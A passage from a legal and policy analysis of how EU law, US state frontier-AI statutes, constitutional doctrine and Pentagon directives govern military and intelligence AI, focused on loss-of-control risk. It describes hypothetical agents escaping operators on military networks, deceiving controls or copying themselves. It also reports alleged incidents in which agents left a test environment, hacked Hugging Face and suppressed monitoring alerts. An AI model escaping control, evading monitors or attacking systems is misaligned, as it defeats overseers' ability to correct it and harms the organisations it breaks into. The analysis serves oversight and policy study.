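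The facts also differ, because the telecommunications companies were acting under legal compulsion and handling the data of millions of customers, whereas a defence contractor usually chooses to sell its product. Even a court that accepted Verfassungsblog's principle might not extend it to an ordinary purchase.

The Court is therefore more likely to narrow the meaning of "national security" than to bring every military contractor under the Act. Verfassungsblog cites a long line of judgments that interpreted security exceptions strictly, and the Court could read the word "exclusively" the same way. If it went further and applied the Act to all private firms, agencies would still be exempt for whatever they built themselves. They would then have a reason to move sensitive projects in-house, where outsiders would see even less of them.

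Other EU law still applies to some of this work. A Verfassungsblog post argues that data-protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply when an agency's AI relies on personal data that private companies collected. These laws protect the people whose data is used, but they do not require anyone to test whether an AI agent can escape its operators' control.

### The Council of Europe's convention

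In 2024, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Article 3 of the convention distinguishes between defence and national security, which the EU Act treats alike. It excludes national defence entirely. A state is not required to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that it acts consistently with international law, including human-rights law, and respects its democratic institutions.

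Constantino and van der Linden describe a narrower exemption in a December 2023 draft of the convention, which covered only the protection of "essential" national-security interests. The final text dropped the word "essential". It also doesn't require the purpose to be exclusively national security, as the EU AI Act does, so a mixed-purpose activity might escape the convention more easily than the Act.

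The convention's reference to human rights adds little to European states' existing obligations. Verfassungsblog notes that the older European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security and that every EU member state has joined it. A person whom an intelligence agency's AI wrongly identified as a terrorist could perhaps bring a claim under that treaty, but only after the harm had occurred. The exemption leaves states free to skip the newer convention's requirements to assess and reduce risks beforehand, which are closer to what is needed to correct such errors.

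The convention also has a research exclusion, which is narrower than the EU's in one respect. The exclusion does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, even in a laboratory. The convention could therefore in principle cover a dangerous experiment, but not one that a state classified as national defence.

### Guidance and proposals for change

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) include a section on the military and national-security exclusion. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary in the European criminal law journal eucrim, reports that the Commission wants the Act's exclusions interpreted narrowly so that they do not undermine its protective aims. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

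The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page describes the exclusion imprecisely, saying that the Act exempts systems "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national-security purposes. Under the Act, the exemption depends on how people market and use a system, not on its designers' intentions. A crop-monitoring system that was not designed for military use would still be exempt when an army used it to watch a border.

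Until a case reaches the Court, much depends on how national authorities apply the exclusion, and Verfassungsblog expects them to differ. It cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a precedent for governments invoking national security too broadly. But it doubts that the exclusion will matter much in practice. Agencies often lack the money and skill to build their own AI, and companies may not find it profitable to develop products for national security alone. A company that also sells to civilian customers has to comply with the Act anyway.

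That prediction looks less reliable now that European defence budgets are growing. Besliu describes two projects funded by the European Defence Fund. FaRADAI received €18 million to develop adaptive AI for military settings with little data, and EU-GUARDIAN received €13.5 million to automate responses to cyber incidents on military networks. Companies in both projects also sell dual-use technology. No single EU institution has the authority to track what happens to the systems after the funding ends, and a Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the fund's role is limited to research and development.

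Critics disagree about the remedy. Ajanovic wants prohibitions, safeguards and oversight for military and national-security AI itself, arguing that checks at the point of civilian use come too late. Constantino and van der Linden would have preferred common EU rules for intelligence services, with continuous oversight and tests of necessity and proportionality. They concede that national law can sometimes be enough. Dutch intelligence services, for example, must already ensure the quality of their data and use trustworthy algorithms, which may come close to what the Act requires. They are concerned about member states whose services have worse records.

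Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that military AI already has to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice. He also thinks national sovereignty prevents the EU from supervising these systems centrally the way the US Department of Defense can. Member states could adopt shared standards for EU-funded projects, but each would keep the final decision. Shared standards would be easier to achieve than amending Article 2(3), though they would leave governments to supervise themselves.

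In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended two paragraphs of Article 2 and added another, but left the military and national-security exclusion unchanged. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as policing, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, a police force that borrows a military system will be within the Act's scope but will not have to meet most of the high-risk requirements.

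## US state frontier-AI laws and the limits set by federal supremacy

EU legislators chose to exclude military AI from the AI Act, whereas the US Constitution would have prevented state legislators from regulating the armed forces. States could still decide how to treat the private companies that supply the armed forces, and California, New York and Illinois kept most of those companies' duties in place.

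The three statutes share much of their wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended RAISE Act in March 2026 that closely follows California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws set a national standard in practice because frontier developers operate both in these states and nationwide. The remaining differences are small, but several affect defense work.

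### What the statutes exclude

All three statutes exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of "catastrophic risk", but none has a general exclusion for military work like the one in the EU AI Act. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

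California's legislature added this exclusion to address opponents' concerns. It also lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

The scope of the exclusion is unclear, and no court appears to have settled it. If the military ordered a model to disable an enemy's power grid, the damage would plainly come from federal activity. But if the model spread to civilian hospitals without orders, its developer could argue that the risk still came from a lawful federal operation. A state could reply that the attack on the hospitals was not a government activity because no official chose it. The state's reading fits the text better, since the definition expressly includes a model that evades its user's control, and the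 user may be a federal agency.

Most of the duties depend on this definition, because a developer's framework, pre-release assessments and regular summaries of the risks from internal use all concern catastrophic risk. If the developer's broader reading were right, the developer could leave military operations out of all three.

Incident reporting depends only partly on the definition of catastrophic risk. The statutes list four kinds of "critical safety incident", and two of them do not mention catastrophic risk. These two cover death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of a model, or by theft of or tampering with its weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts). If a military AI agent escaped its operators' control and killed someone, the event would therefore count as a critical safety incident in all three states, however a court read the federal exclusion.

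California also makes an exception for federal contracts. The enacted law, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the operative sections of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have no such clause.

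| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes risks from lawful federal activity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exception for conflicting federal contracts | Yes | No | No |
| Express exception for federal preemption | Yes | No | No |
| Who can be a "frontier developer" | A "person", which the act does not define | Nongovernmental persons only | Nongovernmental persons only |
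| Developer may redact published documents for national security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large developers must file a disclosure statement to operate in the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annual outside audit of large developers | No | No | From January 2028 |

The lack of preemption clauses in the New York and Illinois laws makes no practical difference, because valid federal law overrides state law whether or not a state agrees. California's contract clause does make a difference. With it, California gave up more than the Constitution required, because a contract is not a federal statute and courts do not automatically set aside a state law that conflicts with a contract.

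The clause could let developers withhold a lot of information. Many defense contracts include a standard term that forbids the company from releasing even unclassified information about the contract without a contracting officer's written approval. A developer could argue that this term strictly conflicts with a duty to publish a report on a military version of its model. California could argue that there is no strict conflict until the company has asked for approval and been refused.

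Even then, the clause would excuse only the publication, not the underlying safety work. It also covers only contracts with the developer itself, so it would not protect a developer that licensed its model to a software company holding the Pentagon contract. But an agency and a developer that deal directly can largely decide between themselves what California sees.

### What a supplier to the military still owes

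A company has duties under these laws because it trained a frontier model, regardless of who its customers are. A large developer's framework must cover all its frontier models, including military ones. Delivering a model to the Department of Defense also counts as deployment, because the statutes define deployment as making a model available to a third party. The company must publish a transparency report by the time it delivers a new or substantially modified model. This duty does not yet arise if the company delivers the model mainly for evaluation or further development, so a military trial could take place before the report is published.

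Transparency reports include a model's release date and intended uses, which a military customer might want kept secret. If the developer redacts a report on national security grounds, it must describe what it redacted and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The duties on internal use may be more important for loss of control. Large developers must explain how they manage the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The federal exclusion is weakest when a contractor tests a future military model in its own data center, because this is internal use and the testing is the company's activity rather than the government's.

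California and Illinois also protect safety staff who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a serious danger. Someone who learns of a danger through classified work could lawfully give the details only to people with the right clearance, in practice usually a federal authority.

Small contractors face much weaker enforcement. The statutes' main penalties apply only to large developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A new firm that trained one model for the Pentagon would have to report incidents but would not face these penalties if it failed to do so. If a large federal payment raised its revenue above the threshold, it would become a large developer the following year.

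### Why states cannot regulate the military itself

The doctrine of intergovernmental immunity goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). Maryland had taxed the notes of the Second Bank of the United States, which Congress had created. The Supreme Court struck down the tax because the Constitution makes federal law supreme and because a state that could burden a federal institution could also destroy it.

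The Supreme Court applied the principle to safety regulation in *Hancock v. Train* (1976). Kentucky wanted federal installations, including the Army bases at Fort Knox and Fort Campbell, to obtain state air-pollution permits. The Clean Air Act already required such installations to meet state emission limits, and Kentucky argued that permits were the means of enforcing those limits. The Court ruled against Kentucky because a state may regulate a federal installation only with clear permission from Congress, and the Act did not clearly allow states to require permits from federal installations.

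The same rule protects the Army from state AI laws. Congress could change this, as it did a year after *Hancock* when it required federal installations to get state permits. No federal statute gives states similar authority over military AI.

### When states can regulate contractors

Contractors have less protection from state law than the federal government does. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the state required out-of-state liquor suppliers to file monthly reports on what they shipped to military bases and to label each bottle. The Supreme Court upheld the rules over the federal government's objection that they would raise its costs. Four justices wrote that a state regulation is invalid only if it regulates the federal government directly or discriminates against it or the people it deals with. North Dakota regulated the suppliers, and its liquor laws as a whole treated the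 military better than other buyers.

North Dakota v. United States (1990) is probably the best precedent for applying state AI laws to defense contractors, because the Supreme Court upheld a state reporting duty on companies that sold liquor to the armed forces. Those reports contained no classified information, so the case does not settle what happens when a required report would.

In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the rule against discrimination when it unanimously struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation for illness. The law imposed costs on the federal government's contractors that other employers did not face. The three AI statutes avoid this problem by applying to every frontier developer. A state that wrote a stricter law just for Pentagon suppliers would probably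 lose in court, so states can regulate those suppliers only by regulating everyone else in the same way.

A state law that treats everyone equally can still be unconstitutional if it gives the state control over federal operations. California banned privately run detention centers, including those that held people for federal immigration authorities. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states found that the ban was probably unconstitutional. Although the ban applied to private companies, it would have let California override a federal decision about how to detain people.

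The decision does not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, but it draws on a Supreme Court case that does. That case, *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), involved a builder convicted of working on an Air Force base without a state license. The Court reversed the conviction because the license requirement would have let Arkansas second-guess the federal government's choice of contractor.

State laws that require developers to write a framework or report accidents leave the Pentagon free to buy any model it wants, but a state power to block a model's release would limit that freedom. California's vetoed predecessor to SB 53 would have come closer to such a limit because it required developers to be able to shut down their models.

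The filing rules in New York and Illinois are harder to classify. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement looks like a license, but the statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the state does not judge whether the company is fit to do the work. A court might therefore let the state collect the form and the fee but not let it stop a military project because the form was missing.

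### Conflicts with federal law

Federal law also overrides a state duty if a company cannot obey both, or if the duty would seriously obstruct Congress's goals. For example, a company could not obey both laws if a state required it to give classified information to an official without a clearance, because federal law makes that disclosure a crime.

The conflict may affect only part of a duty. The Illinois auditor is entitled to all materials the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect national security, the company may ban notes and copies or require the auditor to read the material on its premises, but an auditor without a clearance could not see a classified file even under those conditions. The audit could still cover the company's unclassified models and general procedures, so the company would have a weak case for refusing the whole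 audit because of one secret contract.

Arguments about obstruction are less predictable. The Pentagon could claim that state paperwork delays the rapid adoption of AI that the president ordered in his June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11. But a presidential memorandum lacks the force of a statute, and courts would normally look for a law or regulation that the state was obstructing.

### Lawsuits over harm

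New York and Illinois give victims no right to sue under their AI statutes, but all three states leave existing remedies in place. An injured person could therefore still sue a contractor under ordinary tort law, which covers harm caused by negligence or defective products.

A claim against the federal government would usually fail. Congress has allowed some tort suits against it, but not suits over officials' policy judgments or the military's combat activities in wartime. The contractor may be the only available defendant, and it has its own defense.

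*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) arose from the death of a Marine pilot who drowned when his helicopter crashed into the sea. His father blamed the design of the escape hatch. The Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions hold:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications for the equipment,
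- the equipment met them, and
- the manufacturer warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

AI models fit this test badly because training produces their behavior and nobody specifies most of it in advance. If the Pentagon bought a commercial model that turned out to deceive its operators, the developer would struggle to argue that the government had approved a precise specification for the deception. The developer would have a stronger defense if officials had ordered it to remove a particular safeguard and the removal caused the harm. The defense also gives suppliers a reason to tell the government about known flaws, because they can lose its protection if they don't.

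In *Hencely v. Fluor*, the Supreme Court considered how far a related defense protects contractors in a war zone. In 2016 a suicide bomber who worked for one of Fluor's subcontractors attacked Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a soldier badly injured in the attack, sued Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber. A federal appeals court dismissed his claims because they arose from the military's combat activities. In 2026 the Supreme Court let them proceed because the government had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct Hencely complained of. An AI supplier therefore can't avoid such a suit merely because its model failed during a military operation.

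Secrecy can defeat a claim even if no immunity applies. Under the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the federal government can keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. Only the government can invoke the privilege, but it can intervene in a case between a contractor and someone else to do so. The plaintiff must then prove the claim without that evidence, and a court may dismiss the case if the contractor could not defend itself without revealing secrets.

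State officials would face the same obstacle. An attorney general who suspected a contractor of hiding an AI failure could sue for a penalty, but a contractor that had acted under federal direction could often move the case to federal court. The logs of what the AI did might then be unavailable to both sides.

### How the rules apply to four cases

If federal employees train a model at a federal laboratory, almost certainly no state duty applies. New York and Illinois regulate only nongovernmental developers, and *Hancock* would protect the laboratory in California even if a court counted the government as a "person".

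Private companies or consortia run most of the Department of Energy's laboratories under contract, including those that design nuclear weapons. These operators are nongovernmental organizations, so the text of all three statutes could cover them. But in *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court treated a federally owned plant doing federal work as shielded from direct state regulation, even with a private operator, unless Congress clearly allowed it. The laboratories' operators would therefore probably be exempt, though this is less certain than for a laboratory run by federal staff.

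All three statutes cover a private contractor that trains a model only for the Pentagon, provided the contractor has the necessary connection to the state. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a contractor could avoid it by training a model in Texas for a base in Virginia.

If the company falls under a state's law, it probably still has to assess the model during internal testing, avoid false statements and respect its staff's whistleblower rights, because none of these duties requires it to disclose secrets to the public or lets the state veto the purchase. This is not certain, because no court has applied these statutes to a company whose only customer is the military. Publication duties would survive only in heavily redacted form, and in California the contract might remove them altogether. If the company worked inside a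 federally owned facility, *Goodyear Atomic* could strengthen its claim to full immunity.

When a company adapts its public model for classified use, its state-law duties for the public model still apply in full. This is nearly as certain as the federal laboratory's immunity from state law, because the company sells the public model to civilians and the federal government has no legal interest in hiding that model's published assessments.

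It is less certain that the adapted version requires a transparency report. The developer must publish one only if the version is "substantially modified", and must explain in its own framework how it decides that. If it decides that training on surveillance reports is not a substantial modification, it need not publish anything new. Otherwise, it must publish a report but can redact it.

State law may also not cover additional training done by military staff or a contractor. A frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. A contractor that used a small fraction of that on someone else's model would probably not qualify, and a federal agency would be immune. The original developer's framework would still apply to its own models, but it is doubtful that a copy the military has changed still counts as one of them.

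If an AI agent escaped its operators' control on a classified, air-gapped military network and someone died as a result, the developer's duty to report would begin only when it learned of the incident. California allows 15 days from discovery, while in Illinois and New York the 72-hour period can start once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. If the military told the developer nothing, the reporting period would never begin.

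If the company did know, it would in principle have to report the death, because loss of control that kills someone counts as an incident despite the federal exclusion. Many less deadly failures would not count. The statutes cover deception a model uses to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. On an air-gapped network those controls may belong to the military, so an agent that deceived only soldiers might not count as an incident. Neither might an agent that copied itself to other servers without hurting anyone.

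The redaction provision covers published documents and does not mention incident reports, but federal secrecy law would almost certainly keep the classified details out of the report. It is much less clear whether the company would still have to file a bare notice with the date and a short description. It probably would not if the system's existence itself were secret.

If a classified incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. This duty fits classified incidents better than other duties do, because the authority could be a federal law-enforcement agency with cleared staff, and it would probably survive a federal supremacy challenge.

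States could also accept federal reporting in place of their own. Each statute allows a federal rule to be designated if it is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer that follows the designated rule meets the state's reporting duty. California and Illinois do not require that the state receive the report, so a classified federal channel could qualify. New York requires a copy of each report, which would raise the secrecy problem again. Illinois accepts a federal rule only if it also requires comparable independent audits.

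### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The strongest protection in the four cases comes from the duties on a company's public model, and a broad federal preemption statute would remove those too. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption then tried to put it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on military policy. A bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose this (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress passed the defense bill without the preemption provision.

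President Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes as part of the background to New York's law. He directed the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Department of Commerce to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. The order also put some states at risk of losing federal broadband money. It did not invalidate any state law, because a president cannot do that without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

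An analysis on Mondaq sets out three legal arguments that the order made possible. One is that the Federal Trade Commission could investigate whether state rules against biased outputs force models to produce false results. That argument has little to do with the three frontier statutes, which do not regulate bias.

The government could also argue that forcing a developer to publish a safety framework violates the First Amendment. This argument is a more serious threat. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law that required social-media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A safety framework is less political than a definition of hate speech, so the precedent may not extend to it. If it did, the public would lose the frameworks for civilian models, which are also the best published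 evidence about the models the military buys.

The last argument is that one state's rules burden commerce in every other state, since a developer can't easily build a separate model for New York. That argument became much weaker in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's standards for pork from pigs raised in other states.

None of these challenges specifically concerns military use. If they succeeded, civilian developers would have fewer duties, and the gap between regulated and exempt programs would shrink only because both would be poorly regulated. Congress could instead replace the state laws with a federal law that also covered defense suppliers and was enforced by inspectors with security clearances, which no state could do alone.

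### California's suit against OpenAI

California has acted against a frontier developer without relying on SB 53. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its AI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The suit is the first by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

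Bonta's claims rest on older law. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for a case about the break-in because most of its incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Its category for models that deceive their developers might better fit other allegations. The complaint notes that OpenAI's internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

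After the attack, OpenAI argued that California's law should be strengthened to go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026). Months earlier, a watchdog group had accused the company of breaking the existing law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI denied this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026).

Press accounts of the suit describe failures in OpenAI's own research environment and do not mention its work for the Department of Defense. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) relays the attorney general's allegation that agents entered government databases holding sensitive health information, which would make those governments victims of the AI rather than users of it.

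The suit could still affect defense work indirectly. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. If OpenAI tested a model more carefully before selling it, the version on classified networks would benefit too. An order about the company's general testing would probably be constitutional, since it would apply to OpenAI's conduct rather than the Pentagon's. But if the order delayed a model the military had already contracted for, OpenAI or the Department of Justice could cite *GEO Group* to argue that California was controlling a federal operation.

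The investigation before the suit also shows that a state can struggle to get the facts even when they aren't classified. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. The complaint describes the response as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, as quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). His office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

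Bonta can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over more records. If the same 80 incidents had happened on a classified network, the federal government could have asked the judge to keep the records secret, and Bonta might never have known which ones to request.

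## The rules military and intelligence agencies apply to their own AI

A military AI program that no civilian regulator can reach may still have to pass a weapons review, follow a presidential memorandum and answer to an inspector general. The effect of these rules depends on what they require, who can waive them and who checks compliance. Most of the American rules are executive policy, not statute, so the officials who issue them can usually change them without Congress's approval.

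### The directive on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, is the oldest and most detailed of these rules. It applies mainly to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets, so a person does not have to approve every shot.

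Before development begins, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon. A similar panel reviews it again before anyone fields it. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area the commander has set, and that it will stop or request instructions if it cannot. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

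Some weapons skip the senior review, including supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a base or ship. The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's computers, however much damage the agent could do. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on the meaning of "autonomous weapons", the directive's core category.

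NSPM-11, the president's June 2026 memorandum, ordered the department to update the directive to account for AI's changing capabilities. Washinmura's *White House to Accelerate AI for National Security* (2026), a machine-written summary of a news report, gives the deadline as 90 days, which would fall in early September. A 2023 statute requires the department to notify the defense committees of any change.

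Military doctrine has moved toward giving AI more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing them. The principles describe future systems in which AI would initiate actions while people monitor, whereas people initiate actions now. The document calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Although the document is unclassified, the latest edition available to the public dates from 2018.

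### Principles for all military AI

The department's AI Ethical Principles, adopted in February 2020, apply far more widely than the weapons directive. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "governable" principle is the most relevant to loss of control. Designers must build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and operators must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principle does not specify how reliably these controls must work.

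A 2021 memorandum from the deputy secretary turned the principles into six "Responsible AI" tenets covering governance, trust among military users, testing and monitoring, requirements, cooperation and the workforce. The memorandum has little force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the congressional audit of these policies, told KJZZ that the department has signaled that people should implement it, but "it's not a department instruction." Program managers therefore do not need a waiver to ignore a tenet.

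A 2022 plan assigned 64 tasks for putting the tenets into practice. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who leads the department's AI work, provides guidance, and the services and defense agencies carry it out with their own staff. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on 14 October 2026 by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), includes officials' description of the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, whose job is to speed up adoption by building trust. The division was supposed to do this through rigorous testing and monitoring while also streamlining regulatory barriers. It was not set up as an independent regulator that could stop a project.

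### What the White House requires

*Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NSPM-11 replaced President Biden's October 2024 memorandum and rescinded its accompanying guidance. The framework attached to the old memorandum had prohibited some uses outright, including removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Congress had separately endorsed human action in nuclear decisions in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, but as a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban.

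The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) went to the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy as well as the military, so it has a wider reach than any Pentagon directive. Its "assurance" pillar is relevant to loss of control because it requires agencies to ensure that the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Someone still has to decide what evidence would show that an AI agent is controllable, and an agency under orders to adopt AI faster has reason to accept weak evidence. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticizes the memorandum for paying "lip service" to constitutional rights, but that complaint is more about surveillance than control.

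Civilian agencies follow stricter and more public rules. The White House budget office requires them to test high-impact AI and monitor it after deployment, but its April 2025 memorandum still excludes national security systems. Federal law defines these as systems used for intelligence, for commanding forces, in weapons or directly in military missions. The definition leaves out routine payroll and personnel systems, so a military payroll system could face rules that do not apply to an AI agent planning a campaign. Civilian agencies must also inventory their AI uses, but the Department of Defense is exempt, as GAO noted in an earlier review of generative AI.

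Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, set up voluntary testing of civilian frontier models by the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic-intelligence service. The order also directs federal agencies to develop cybersecurity standards and ways to evaluate advanced AI, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Companies submit models before public release, so a model that a contractor built only for an intelligence agency would fall outside the scheme. The tests could still make exempt programs safer if the NSA found a dangerous flaw in a commercial model and warned the agencies that use it. But the NSA has an interest in exploiting the hacking capabilities it finds as well as in guarding against them.

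### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy, issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), changed the incentives around all the department's rules. He wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release. Officials in charge of its lead projects must report each month on how fast they deploy AI, but the strategy contains no comparable measure of safety. It also redefines "Responsible AI" to emphasize models free of ideological "tuning" and of suppliers' limits on lawful military use.

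Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues the goals its designers intended. If the secretary meant it that way, he accepted a leading cause of loss of control in order to move faster. But government offices often use the word to mean agreement between departments or consistency with policy.

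The strategy never defines "alignment". It uses related forms of the word to refer to policy, as when Hegseth orders existing AI guidance to be brought into line with his own. The sentence about alignment appears among instructions to shorten cycle times, and Hegseth made almost the same remark in a January speech at SpaceX, quoted by KJZZ, while complaining about committee cycles that take months or years. The bureaucratic meaning therefore seems somewhat more likely. But the technical meaning remains possible, because the next paragraph concerns frontier models and people who write about those usually know it. The sentence is weak evidence that the department knowingly accepts AI with the wrong goals.

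The strategy creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes testing, certification and authorizations to operate (the security approvals a system needs before it runs on a military network). Directive 3000.09, the ethical principles and the department's own requirement for legal reviews of weapons are policy, so the board appears able to waive them. It cannot waive the law of war. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers or report them to Congress.

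The under secretary for research and engineering sets up this board and receives the monthly reports on speed. The same official has supervised the CDAO since August 2025 and sits on the panel that reviews autonomous weapons before development. One person therefore helps apply the rules, can waive them and is accountable for how fast projects move. An under secretary could use this position to insist on safety, but would get no credit for it under the strategy's measures.

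### What congressional auditors found

GAO's October 2026 review tested how far programs follow the Responsible AI tenets. A Senate committee had asked for it in 2024. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one selected project, out of 378 that the department had reported by February 2026. The ten included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. Most respondents had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets, and some projects were still at an early stage. Three answers drew most of the attention:

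- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said that the requirements for their project did not match the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

A safety assessment is meant to find risks, so the first answer is not necessarily bad news. The four projects whose teams reported no risks might be safer, or their teams might not have looked. The second answer is more troubling because military testers check a system against its written requirements. If those leave out the ability to shut the system down, testers may never examine it. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) puts the finding more strongly, reporting that four projects had no requirements that matched the tenets.

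Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are. If GAO had drawn them at random, finding three with uncertain monitoring would be consistent with a true rate between about 7 and 65 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But GAO did not choose the projects at random, so even that range does not describe the whole department. The answers also came from officials describing their own work. The survey does show that such gaps exist, and that a project can reach an audit without its official knowing who will monitor it in use.

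GAO's findings about the central office do not depend on the sample. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were still incomplete. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that only three of the Responsible AI Division's ten authorized posts were filled in February, and that officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. The council where program staff discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had in that period.

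GAO recommended that the department give the council a formal charter and address the division's staffing. The department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on older recommendations. One concerns a timeline for identifying who belongs to the AI workforce. In response, the department had promised to assign job codes by September 2026, but it had given GAO no further information by September 2025. The responsible office may also be changing again. In October 2026, Soldier Systems (2026) published an announcement from a new "Super Intelligence Office", which supports the Maven targeting software and appears to be the CDAO's office under another name.

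### Inspectors general and Congress

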